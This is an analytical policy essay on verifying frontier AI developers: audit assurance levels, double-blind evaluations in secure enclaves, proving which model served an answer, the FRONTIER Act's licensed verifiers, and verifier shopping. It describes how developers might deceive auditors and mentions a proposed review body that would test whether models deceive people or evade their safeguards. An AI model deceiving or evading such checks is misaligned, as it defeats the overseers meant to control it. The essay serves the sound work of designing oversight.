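| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, including their weights; continuous monitoring; any relevant record or employee | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice and physical tests of chips | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

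The levels would apply, for example, to a developer's claim that its filters against biological weapons run on every channel through which people use its models. Such a claim could be false by mistake, as it would have been during the eleven months when Anthropic had no filters on its contractors' chats.

At AAL-1, the auditor tests one product and relies on the company's word for nearly everything else. It could conclude at most that it found no failure of that product's filters in three weeks. It could only repeat what the company had said about other channels, so it would probably have missed the contractors. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report among the first audits at this level.

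An AAL-2 auditor gathers its own evidence. It repeats some of the company's tests, asks staff in several departments what they do in practice, and checks that the model it tested is the one in use. It still has to trust that the areas it sampled resemble the rest and that nobody is actively deceiving it. It could conclude that the filters ran on every channel it sampled. If the company listed all 20 of its channels and the auditor picked five at random, it would have a 25% chance of including the faulty one.

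At AAL-3, no part of the company is off limits, and automatic monitoring runs for years. The auditor could say that the filters ran on every known deployment, and that its accounting of computing power ruled out a large undisclosed one. Continuous monitoring should have caught the contractor gap in much less than eleven months. The auditor has to trust its monitoring equipment, and the public has to trust that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

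AAL-4 is for cases in which the company, or a government behind it, may be doing everything it can to cheat. Several separately chosen teams would check one another's work, insiders could earn rewards for reporting violations, and the chips would produce evidence of what they had run. The auditors could then support the claim about filters even if the company had tried to hide exceptions. They would still have to assume that well-studied cryptography is secure and that no one has used a completely new method of evasion.

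The grade measures confidence in an audit's findings, not the safety of the company's AI, so an AAL-3 audit could firmly establish that a company's filters are bad. Developers will be tempted to advertise their level as a safety rating. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's current arrangement with Anthropic looks like AAL-2 in its access to staff and documents, but Anthropic can choose what to exclude, which the higher levels would not allow.

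### A test that neither side could read

AAL-4 depends partly on hardware attestation, a way to prove what software a computer is running. In the summer of 2026, AVERI used attestation for the much smaller task of keeping test questions secret from the developer of the model being tested.

When evaluators test a proprietary model through its API, their questions reach the developer's computers and may end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. A developer can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has to trust the promise. The developer could instead hand over the weights, but as far as Trask and colleagues know, no developer has ever given an outside evaluator readable frontier weights for this purpose.

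The 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's institute ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public data set, so it protected nothing valuable. In the 2026 test, both sides had something valuable to protect. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and AVERI supplied questions that no model had ever processed, from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the nonprofit MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Singapore's AI Safety Institute later ran its own test with its own questions.

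Both tests took place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. AVERI's test ran in Google's cloud, on a machine with Intel's memory encryption and a single Nvidia H100 chip. Before sending anything secret, each party could get proof of what software the enclave contained.

Attestation starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor. The processor derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that authenticate the matching public key. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the processor signs a report containing these hashes with its private key. A user checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the expected software. The user also supplies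 a fresh random number that must appear in the signed report, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The report includes an encryption key that the enclave created when it started, so the user knows that the data will go only to that enclave.

Then the two parties submit their code, and nothing runs until both have approved it. This is awkward when the code is a trade secret. The design that Trask and colleagues describe lets an evaluator approve code it can't fully read. A party can black out passages as long as a program confirms that they use only operations from an agreed list, which would include adding two arrays of numbers but not sending data over the network.

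Google's weights and AVERI's questions reached the enclave over separate encrypted connections and were combined only inside it, where the model answered the questions. AVERI had encrypted the questions, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which its staff graded. Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, and AVERI never saw the weights.

AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few numbers. The partners published the method, but MINT Research found that they had published no safety score for the model. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts API credits from Google DeepMind and other developers.

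### What the test proved

When fully implemented, the method shows that the approved code ran on the weights Google loaded and that neither side saw the other's secrets. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell somewhat short of this. Rebuilding the model's software entirely from open-source parts would have been too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only permitted operations. Outsiders could not rebuild Google's operating system for the enclave and get the same hash, because each build used private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

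An enclave normally protects a user as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. In this test, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer of the model AVERI was testing. Google's statement that it could not see the questions is credible, because it had little reason to risk its reputation for some questions about a cheap model. But the method is supposed to work between parties that distrust each other, so a trial using another company's cloud or an independent attestation service would be more convincing.

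*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the model as "frontier class". Flash-Lite would hardly count as a frontier model under AVERI's own definition, because it was the cheapest model in its family and had been on general release for 13 months.

Attestation can't show whether 100 prompts about weapons resemble what an attacker would try, or whether the graders recognised a dangerous answer. Keeping the prompts secret also makes grading errors harder to find, because Google can't dispute a judgement about an answer it hasn't seen. AVERI could show Google a few examples, but those prompts would then be of little use for future tests.

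The test also covered one model in isolation, which can lead to abstraction errors, according to the paper on auditing. Its scope was therefore closer to the bottom of AVERI's scale, even though it used a technique from the top.

### Proving which model gave an answer

AVERI's test did not show that customers get the model that was in the enclave. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that when a customer sends a request to a named model, nothing in the exchange proves which model wrote the response. The paper cites an earlier finding that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights. Those services were hosting open-weight models and could save money by running cheaper versions, so the finding doesn't show that frontier developers swap models. Researchers could detect the mismatch only because they had the original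 weights for comparison.

Researchers have tried three approaches to this problem in the past two years. The simplest is to look for a fingerprint in the model's answers. *One Token Is Enough* studies trivial questions that a model can answer with a single token. For example, when asked for a random digit a few hundred times, one model may return 7 far more often than another. This method needs only ordinary access to the model, but it gives a probability rather than certainty, and it requires a trustworthy sample of the real model's answers. An enclave test could provide that sample if the evaluator added some harmless questions.

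A stronger approach is to run the public service in an enclave too. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype meant to let users verify that the model they are talking to complies with an audit. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that two large cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, don't yet let customers request answers with an attestation, although both companies sell enclaves for other purposes.

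The third approach relies on mathematical proof instead of trusted hardware. A developer publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes the weights without revealing them, and later proves that a particular answer came from those weights. Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work into one proof per layer of the model, but is meant for uses that can wait minutes for a proof, such as audits and important medical or legal decisions. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a scheme that added less than 1% to the provider's computing time with LLaMA2, a much smaller model than today's best. *FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) is designed for commercial APIs and saves work by proving only a sample of the calculations.

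A developer doesn't have to prove every answer. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary customer, receives an answer, and only then reveals itself and demands a proof. If an audit always detects a substituted answer, then by the calculation behind the rule of three, about 300 audits give a 95% chance of catching a developer that uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, and 29 are enough if it does so for 10%. The method fails if the developer can recognise the auditor in advance.

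An evaluator could combine these pieces by testing weights with a known commitment inside an enclave, having the developer publish the commitment, and relying on surprise audits to check that customers were getting the same weights. This would be much stronger evidence that the tested and deployed models match than a statement in a system card.

It would not have settled the question about GPT-5.5, because the uncertainty was about the safeguards around the model. Brundage and colleagues observe that there has been little research on whether outsiders can reliably detect changes to filters or hidden instructions. The safeguards could also run inside an attested enclave, but an enclave, as *AI Identity* (2026) puts it, "will faithfully execute whatever code it is given". Attestation would show only that the approved software was running, so someone would still have to test whether the filters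 work.

### Secrecy, cost and the supply of auditors

Isaac and colleagues write that double-blind evaluations "eliminate" the old compromise between exposing the questions and exposing the weights. That seems about right for fixed sets of questions, apart from the issues the pilot left unresolved. The larger conflict between secrecy and verification remains, because most of the disputed evidence in earlier cases did not come from fixed sets of questions. METR's best evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research, for example, came from interviews and internal data, and the hard question was how much of it the public could see.

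Enclaves could help with part of that. An auditor and a developer could agree on a program that searches the developer's traffic logs and reveals only how many chats bypassed the filters. This would work for a question somebody had thought to ask, if the logs were complete, but it could not replace METR's broad access at Anthropic.

The technique also didn't require the partners to keep the score private. Before the code runs, both sides decide who receives the result, so they could agree to make it public. The developer then couldn't suppress a bad score after seeing it. A program approved by both sides would have to grade the answers inside the enclave, and it would be less reliable than AVERI's staff on subtle answers. For a benchmark with clear answers, this arrangement would improve on current practice.

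The slowdown from encryption is a minor objection. Trask and colleagues put it at under 5%, citing Nvidia's measurements, and say the real bottleneck was legal agreements and code review. Both should become easier once there are standard contracts and software. The broader audits are expensive, but Illinois will require audits only of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom a $1 million audit would cost at most 0.2% of revenue. Scale is a harder problem for the enclaves, because the largest models need many chips working together and the pilot used one.

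The strength of the objection about hardware makers depends on who is trying to cheat. Attestation would prove nothing if the secret numbers in the chips leaked or a manufacturer certified a false key. In an ordinary commercial audit, Intel or Nvidia would seem to have little reason to take that risk to help a customer steal test questions. A rival government, however, would be much less willing to trust an American chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers and unsolved technical problems among the main weaknesses of security features built into AI chips, and says that insecure chips may have to be replaced. It recommends combining these features with other kinds of evidence, including separate monitoring devices, interviews and protected whistleblowers, which would mean that a false attestation had to be consistent with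 the other evidence.

A shortage of qualified auditors may be the tightest constraint on the higher levels. AAL-3 calls for several accredited auditors per company, and AAL-4 for teams that share no dependencies. Giving each of six developers two teams of six, the size of METR's group at Anthropic, would take 72 people. Many of the best-qualified candidates own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and graduate students, and using recent employees of developers for narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, since a small firm might otherwise refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit.

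These measures would take years to produce experienced auditors. A government that required AAL-3 audits in 2027 would probably get AAL-2 audits labeled AAL-3. It would do better to require AAL-2 and check that auditors deliver it.

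## Licensed private verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators who now work inside them, and no American public body decides who is qualified to do that work. One proposal is for governments to license private firms, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to evaluate developers. A government would set the safety outcome it wants, and the IVOs would develop their own tests for that outcome and apply them to developers, who would pay for the work. In most versions, a developer that passes gets a legal benefit, such as some protection against lawsuits, and a verifier that does poor work can lose its licence.

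Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them do, and that a test written into a statute soon goes out of date. A private verifier could update its tests as quickly as the models change.

### From regulatory markets to a federal bill

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a scheme of this kind, which Hadfield calls "regulatory markets", and they have recently updated it. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators, which governments would license and hold to account for safety. The policy researcher Keller Scholl adds in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that these regulators could impose real penalties on a developer without dropping it as a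 client. A verifier that can only grant or refuse a certificate loses income when it refuses, so it has a reason to tolerate small failings.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, proposed a similar arrangement, which he compares with bank supervision. Fathom turned his version into model legislation and backed a California bill, SB 813. The bill would have let a developer earn protection from tort liability (lawsuits over harm) by meeting the standards of a private organization accredited by the state attorney general. It failed this session. Virginia's legislature ordered a study of the approach in April 2026, and in May Connecticut authorized a voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers. Certification under the Connecticut pilot will help a company in court but won't protect it completely.

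In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. They split it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Unlike SB 813, it would require the largest developers to hire a verifier and would give them no protection from lawsuits for doing so. The industry would instead get a single set of federal rules in place of several state laws.

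### What the July bill requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations is a frontier developer, and must publish a report with each new model and notify the government of serious incidents within 72 hours. A "large" frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. Only a "very large" frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must hire a licensed verifier.

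A developer has to exceed both financial thresholds, so a company that spent $20 billion on models for its own use and sold nothing would not need a verifier, or even a published framework, unless an affiliate had enough revenue. Yet outsiders find such internal models the hardest to check. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law would not apply to it until Congress acted.

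A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to describe their methods, list their staff's qualifications and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. This is a good rule because it lets verifiers protect their licences by reporting problems.

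The developer chooses the verifier. The bill requires the developer to "retain" a licensed verifier and leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the under secretary. The bill itself is stricter about the annual auditor, whose fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor and the developer also can't have a financial interest in each other.

Once hired, a verifier would have much stronger rights than METR has at Anthropic or Apollo has at OpenAI. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models the developer uses only internally. A developer that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The developer could impose security rules, but the verifier's report would have to describe any serious limit on its access.

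The verifier must report at least every six months, sending each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to say how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier has another seven days to judge whether that response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the attorney general or a participating state objects to a redaction, the under secretary can read the original and decide whether the bill allows the redaction. Under these rules, Anthropic could still have kept most of METR's evidence on the speed of its research from the public, but a government official would have had the full report.

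Much depends on the under secretary, but *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates the post in one line of its definitions. The rules for frameworks, for verifiers and for deciding which changes to a model count as substantial are all due within 180 days. The bill provides no money for this work except registration fees, which cover only the cost of registration.

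Verification would also start late. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the under secretary issued the rules by the deadline, then took another six months to license the first verifier. Developers would then have a year to hire one, until early 2029.

### Who could stop a release

In the June draft, a verifier that found an imminent threat would have told the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could then have asked a court for an injunction. Fathom praised this arrangement as accountability without a government veto. The July bill would still let attorneys general sue, but mainly over procedure, for example when a developer has no verifier, withholds records or doesn't respond to a report. They could also sue a developer for breaking its own published framework, but the bill doesn't list rejecting the verifier's advice as a violation. If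 a verifier reported that a model's filters were weak and the developer replied that it would change very little, nobody would have a clear right under the bill to have a court stop the release.

The commerce secretary would hold the power to stop a model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The secretary could also ignore the warning, or act without one. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary, whom the secretary would appoint, but wouldn't need the under secretary's agreement.

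The procedure is still a large improvement on the letter that took Fable 5 offline in June. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can demand a hearing, see the information behind the order and require the secretary to show adequate evidence for it. Congress gets a copy within three days. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days unless the secretary renews it on new findings. A federal court can review it.

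However, no court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A secretary could therefore impose another shutdown as long as Fable 5's, which lasted 18 days, without defending the evidence to a judge. The secretary would have to publish final orders, their renewals and the reasons for lifting an order, but not a provisional order itself. If a provisional order lapsed, the public might never learn why the secretary had issued it. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who gave another reason, such as the June letter's concern about military intelligence, could argue that this limit didn't apply.

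Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent. That power would fill the biggest gap in the July text. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised bill that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

### Keeping facts apart from coercion

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder and chief executive, argued for this division of work in an essay in Transformer. Scholl quotes his argument that verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics.

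A verifier that can't block a release has less reason to adjust its findings to get the decision it wants, and a developer may be more open with it, as OpenAI was with AISI over GPT-5.5. Separating verification from the power to block releases also makes political decisions easier to judge. If a verifier publishes its estimate of a danger and an official then bans the model anyway, voters can see that the two disagree about how much danger to accept. In June, nobody outside the government and Anthropic could tell whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much danger to accept.

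Scholl calls the hope of insulating AI testing from politics "fanciful". He says that vaccines are safe but the facts have not protected them from politics, and that Freedman offers no way to prevent the same thing from happening to AI testing. Scholl is right that a good finding doesn't guarantee a good decision. But the vaccine example also shows why separate findings are useful. When a politician makes a false claim about a vaccine, doctors and courts can check it against trial data that the politician didn't produce.

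The FRONTIER Act's standard is a more serious problem for Freedman's argument. Verifiers would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill counts only certain kinds of incident as catastrophes, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, and a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

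Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $200 billion but had a 1% chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000. At $10 million a life, which is in the range that US agencies use, the expected loss is $100 billion. A verifier that used this calculation would have to approve the model, because the benefits are twice the expected loss. Another verifier with the same facts might refuse to accept a 1% chance of a million deaths for any commercial benefit. They would disagree about a political question, and the bill lets a private firm chosen by the developer decide it.

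The FRONTIER Act's outcome standard doesn't settle what "safe enough" means, though Fathom says outcome standards are better than rules about methods because they do settle it. At a Washington panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, said lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The under secretary could settle much of this by regulation, for example by setting the highest acceptable probability for each kind of catastrophe. Verifiers would then estimate the probabilities and leave the limits to an official whom Congress can question.

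### Other ways to divide the work

Anthropic and OpenAI published policy proposals in June. Fathom reports that Anthropic wants government to be able to block or deter the release of a model if outside assessors find the risk unacceptable. Anthropic also wants pooled funding for evaluators and safeguards to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. OpenAI's blueprint for the democratic governance of frontier AI gives government only an advisory role and lets developers hire their own auditors. Fathom has an interest in this comparison because it promotes the regulatory approach against which it judges the proposals.

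Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in Congress on 10 November. The bill would have the NSA itself test models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. He may be right about the most sensitive weapons tests, but his bill would have one intelligence agency both run the tests and, in most cases, judge the results.

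Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. The code exempts models similar to one already shown to be safe, and developers that have looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Because auditors are in short supply, the second exemption could apply to many developers.

| Design | Who picks the tester | Who sets the standard | Who can stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
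|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Congress, with detail from the under secretary | The commerce secretary, if catastrophe is imminent | Bill in a House committee; Trahan is revising it |
| Anthropic's framework | Not the developer alone; safeguards against shopping | CAISI | The government, after a bad outside assessment | Company proposal |
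| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | CAISI, for audit methods only | Nobody; the government advises | Company proposal |
| American AI Security Act | Nobody; the NSA does the testing | The Commerce Department, with defence and intelligence officials | The NSA, unless it misses its deadline of 30 to 60 days | Bill in two House committees |
| EU code of practice | The developer, with exceptions | The developer, within the code's rules | The European Commission, under the EU's AI Act | In force for companies that sign |
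| Illinois act | The developer | The developer's own framework | Nobody; the attorney general seeks penalties | Law; audits begin in 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | No outside audit required | The developer's own framework | Nobody | Law, in force |
| Connecticut pilot | The developer, if it takes part | The state | Nobody | Law; voluntary |

The developer picks the tester in five of the eight designs. The two state laws for frontier developers also let each company write its own standard. The FRONTIER Act is stronger than either law because a verifier could find a company's framework inadequate even if the company followed it.

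The bill would also displace those laws. It bars states from placing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. That draft would have blocked state laws for three years. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia told the December panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill would block state laws on fewer subjects, but with no end date. It also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers, who are among the few people able to tell a verifier what is missing from the records.

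Trahan's revision would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has published a summary of the changes but not the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Any bill this Congress doesn't pass by 3 January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the revised version's chances. But Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and another of the three panelists, the privacy advocate Alan Butler, did not expect one.

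### Shopping for a verifier

LawAI and Scholl both object that verifiers would depend on the companies they judge, and this objection applies to most of the designs in the table. LawAI does not oppose the whole effort, however, since Charlie Bullock, who works there, praised the July bill, according to Capitol Releases.

Suppose an unsafe model has an independent 10% chance of passing each verifier's tests. If the developer can try five verifiers and use the best result, instead of having to accept the first, its chance of getting a pass rises from 10% to 41%, because all five catch the problem only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). This happens even if every verifier is honest and no less careful.

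Shopping among verifiers also makes a certificate less informative. Suppose 10 of 100 models are unsafe, and each verifier passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. With one attempt each, 81 safe models and one unsafe model pass, so about 1% of certified models are unsafe. With five attempts each, nearly all 90 safe models pass, but so do about four unsafe ones, and the unsafe share of certified models rises above 4%.

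The 41% figure assumes that the verifiers make independent mistakes. If they all use the same tests and miss the same faults, a developer gains little by shopping around, and the figure stays near 10%. But these shared failures also make it less useful for a government to require several checks.

This kind of shopping works best if a developer can hide its failed attempts. Under the FRONTIER Act it mostly couldn't, because the under secretary receives each report when the developer does. But the bill does not forbid a developer from asking several firms about their methods before hiring one, or from replacing a strict verifier when the contract ends. Suppose four of five verifiers pass unsafe models 10% of the time and the fifth passes them 50% of the time. A developer that knows which one is lenient could hire it first, raising an unsafe model's chance of passing from 10% to 50% without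 leaving a record of failed attempts with the other four.

### Rating agencies, Arthur Andersen and Boeing

Scholl's main precedent is the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 crash, banks packaged loans and paid an agency to grade the package. If an agency employee thought a package did not deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, just as it would license verifiers. Scholl argues that the agencies had no reason to behave differently. An agency that refused business lost market share at once, while the penalties came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

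The comparison holds better for incentives than for procedure. A bank could abandon a rating it didn't like, but the government would already have a verifier's bad report. In other ways, a verifier might be under more pressure than a rating agency was. There are so few very large developers that losing one could cost a verifier a sixth of its income. Investors who bought inaccurately rated loans lost their own money, so they had some reason to want accurate ratings, but the victims of an AI catastrophe might never have been customers. Scholl expects some buyers even to prefer a developer with a lenient verifier, because that developer could put more effort into the features they want.

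Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, is the usual example of a market punishing a bad auditor. Its clients left after Enron collapsed, and the firm went out of business. Scholl doubts that this would happen again, because governments have since decided not to let large accounting firms fail, for fear that too few would remain. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. A regulator with only three licensed verifiers would have the same difficulty. If it revoked one licence, the other two would have to take on all of that firm's clients, or some developers would have no verifier.

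Andersen's independence was compromised by the large consulting fees it also earned from Enron. The under secretary could prevent this conflict of interest by banning verifiers from doing such work. But investors could sue Andersen for its mistakes, whereas the FRONTIER Act makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim has to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that was merely careless would therefore risk little beyond the loss of its licence.

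The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risks of delegation more than those of competition. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the aircraft. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor reading, and officials did not fully understand how powerful the company had made it. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

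Boeing employed the people who did the checking, so they resemble a developer's internal safety team more than a licensed verifier. The software's fault also came to light within two years, through accidents that investigators could reconstruct, while a weakness in a model's protections against biological weapons could go unnoticed for much longer. The case still shows that an agency that delegates technical work needs enough experts of its own to notice what its delegates miss. The FRONTIER Act gives this job to an office with no budget.

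### Assignment, pooled fees and liability

The simplest remedy for shopping is for the under secretary to assign one of the five verifiers at random. An unsafe model would then pass 18% of the time (the average of four firms at 10% and one at 50%), compared with up to 50% if a well-informed developer chose the verifier. Assigning two verifiers and requiring both to approve would lower this rate further but also hold up more safe models.

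Pooled fees can remove a verifier's financial incentive to be lenient. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from a developer and thinks a critical report would carry a 50% chance of losing the contract. Honesty then costs it $1 million on average. Suppose also that approving the unsafe model carries a 1% chance of a disaster after which the verifier would lose its licence, worth $20 million. That expected loss is only $200,000, so the verifier does better financially by being lenient. If every developer paid into a common fund, and the fund paid whichever verifier the government assigned, a critical report would cost the verifier nothing. The verifier would then do better by being honest, because leniency would still put its licence at a small risk.

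Pooling alone would not be enough, because a strict firm would still lose work if developers chose the verifier and the fund only passed on the fee.

Liability would make leniency more expensive for the verifier. In the same example, the verifier would break even if a disaster cost it another $80 million in damages, since 1% of that is $800,000. That $80 million is less than a tenth of the property damage that counts as a catastrophe under the bill. But a small testing firm doesn't have $80 million, and one that could lose everything over an honest mistake might refuse to assess the riskiest developers. Some immunity is therefore reasonable, but the bill goes too far by protecting carelessness.

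LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that approved an unsafe model at a low premium would lose its own capital, so it would have a reason to hire strict testers and charge risky developers more. Insurance corrects the incentive better than a licence does, at least for losses the insurer would have to pay.

Catastrophes could be far larger than that. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion, and a developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. A safeguard that halved the chance would reduce society's expected loss by $500 million but the insurer's by only $5 million. If the safeguard cost $20 million, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. Before 2008, the insurer AIG guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage debt even though its own money was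 at stake, and it needed a government rescue. Insurance is a good way to deal with ordinary harm. For catastrophic risk, it is useful alongside inspection but can't replace it.

Scholl objects that random assignment destroys the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. Freedman does rely on competition, saying that what will work is "a competitive market of independent verifiers" accountable for real outcomes. But verifiers could compete for the regulator's approval instead of the developers'. The under secretary could send them a mix of ordinary models and models with a known dangerous capability, and assign more work to the firms that caught more of the dangerous ones. Developers already build such models for their own research. Ten dangerous models would usually be enough to tell a careful firm from a lax one. A verifier that misses 10% of dangerous capabilities would miss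 at most two of the ten about 93% of the time, while one that misses half would do that well only about 5% of the time.

Fathom might not object. It wrote in June that participation should be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic, and that a competitive marketplace fits a voluntary system "more naturally than the mandatory one". In July it praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers in its compulsory part, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier view of competition.

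The July text already allows a partial remedy. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, and the clause doesn't seem to require the same verifier to do it. Suppose a developer chose the lax firm, and the under secretary had one of the careful firms reassess a random half of all approved models. An unsafe model would then end up approved about 28% of the time instead of 50%. Reassessing every approved model would reduce this to 5%, at roughly twice the cost.

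## The White House Accord, Hassabis's review body and market power

While Congress considered the FRONTIER Act, the largest AI companies helped shape two voluntary schemes. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the industry pay for a body to review new models before release. In September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls and outside audits. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Either scheme could subject the companies to more checks than they faced before. Critics object that companies that organise their own checks can also use them to hold back smaller rivals.

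### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggested that the United States create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Their fees pay for much of its work, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

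At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

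Taken literally, "up to 30 days" is a weak requirement, because a developer could meet it by handing over a model three days before launch. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be much more useful to testers. Hassabis also gave no date for making the review compulsory and did not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough. Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one.

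Industry would provide most of the body's funding, because Hassabis expects it to need top specialists and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis did not say who would appoint them, how many votes they would have, or whether the companies would also have seats. The body would set the benchmark scores a model must reach to count as a frontier model. Models that score lower, for instance from a startup or a university, would be exempt. Developers would help write the first tests, and later the body would write its own and keep them secret.

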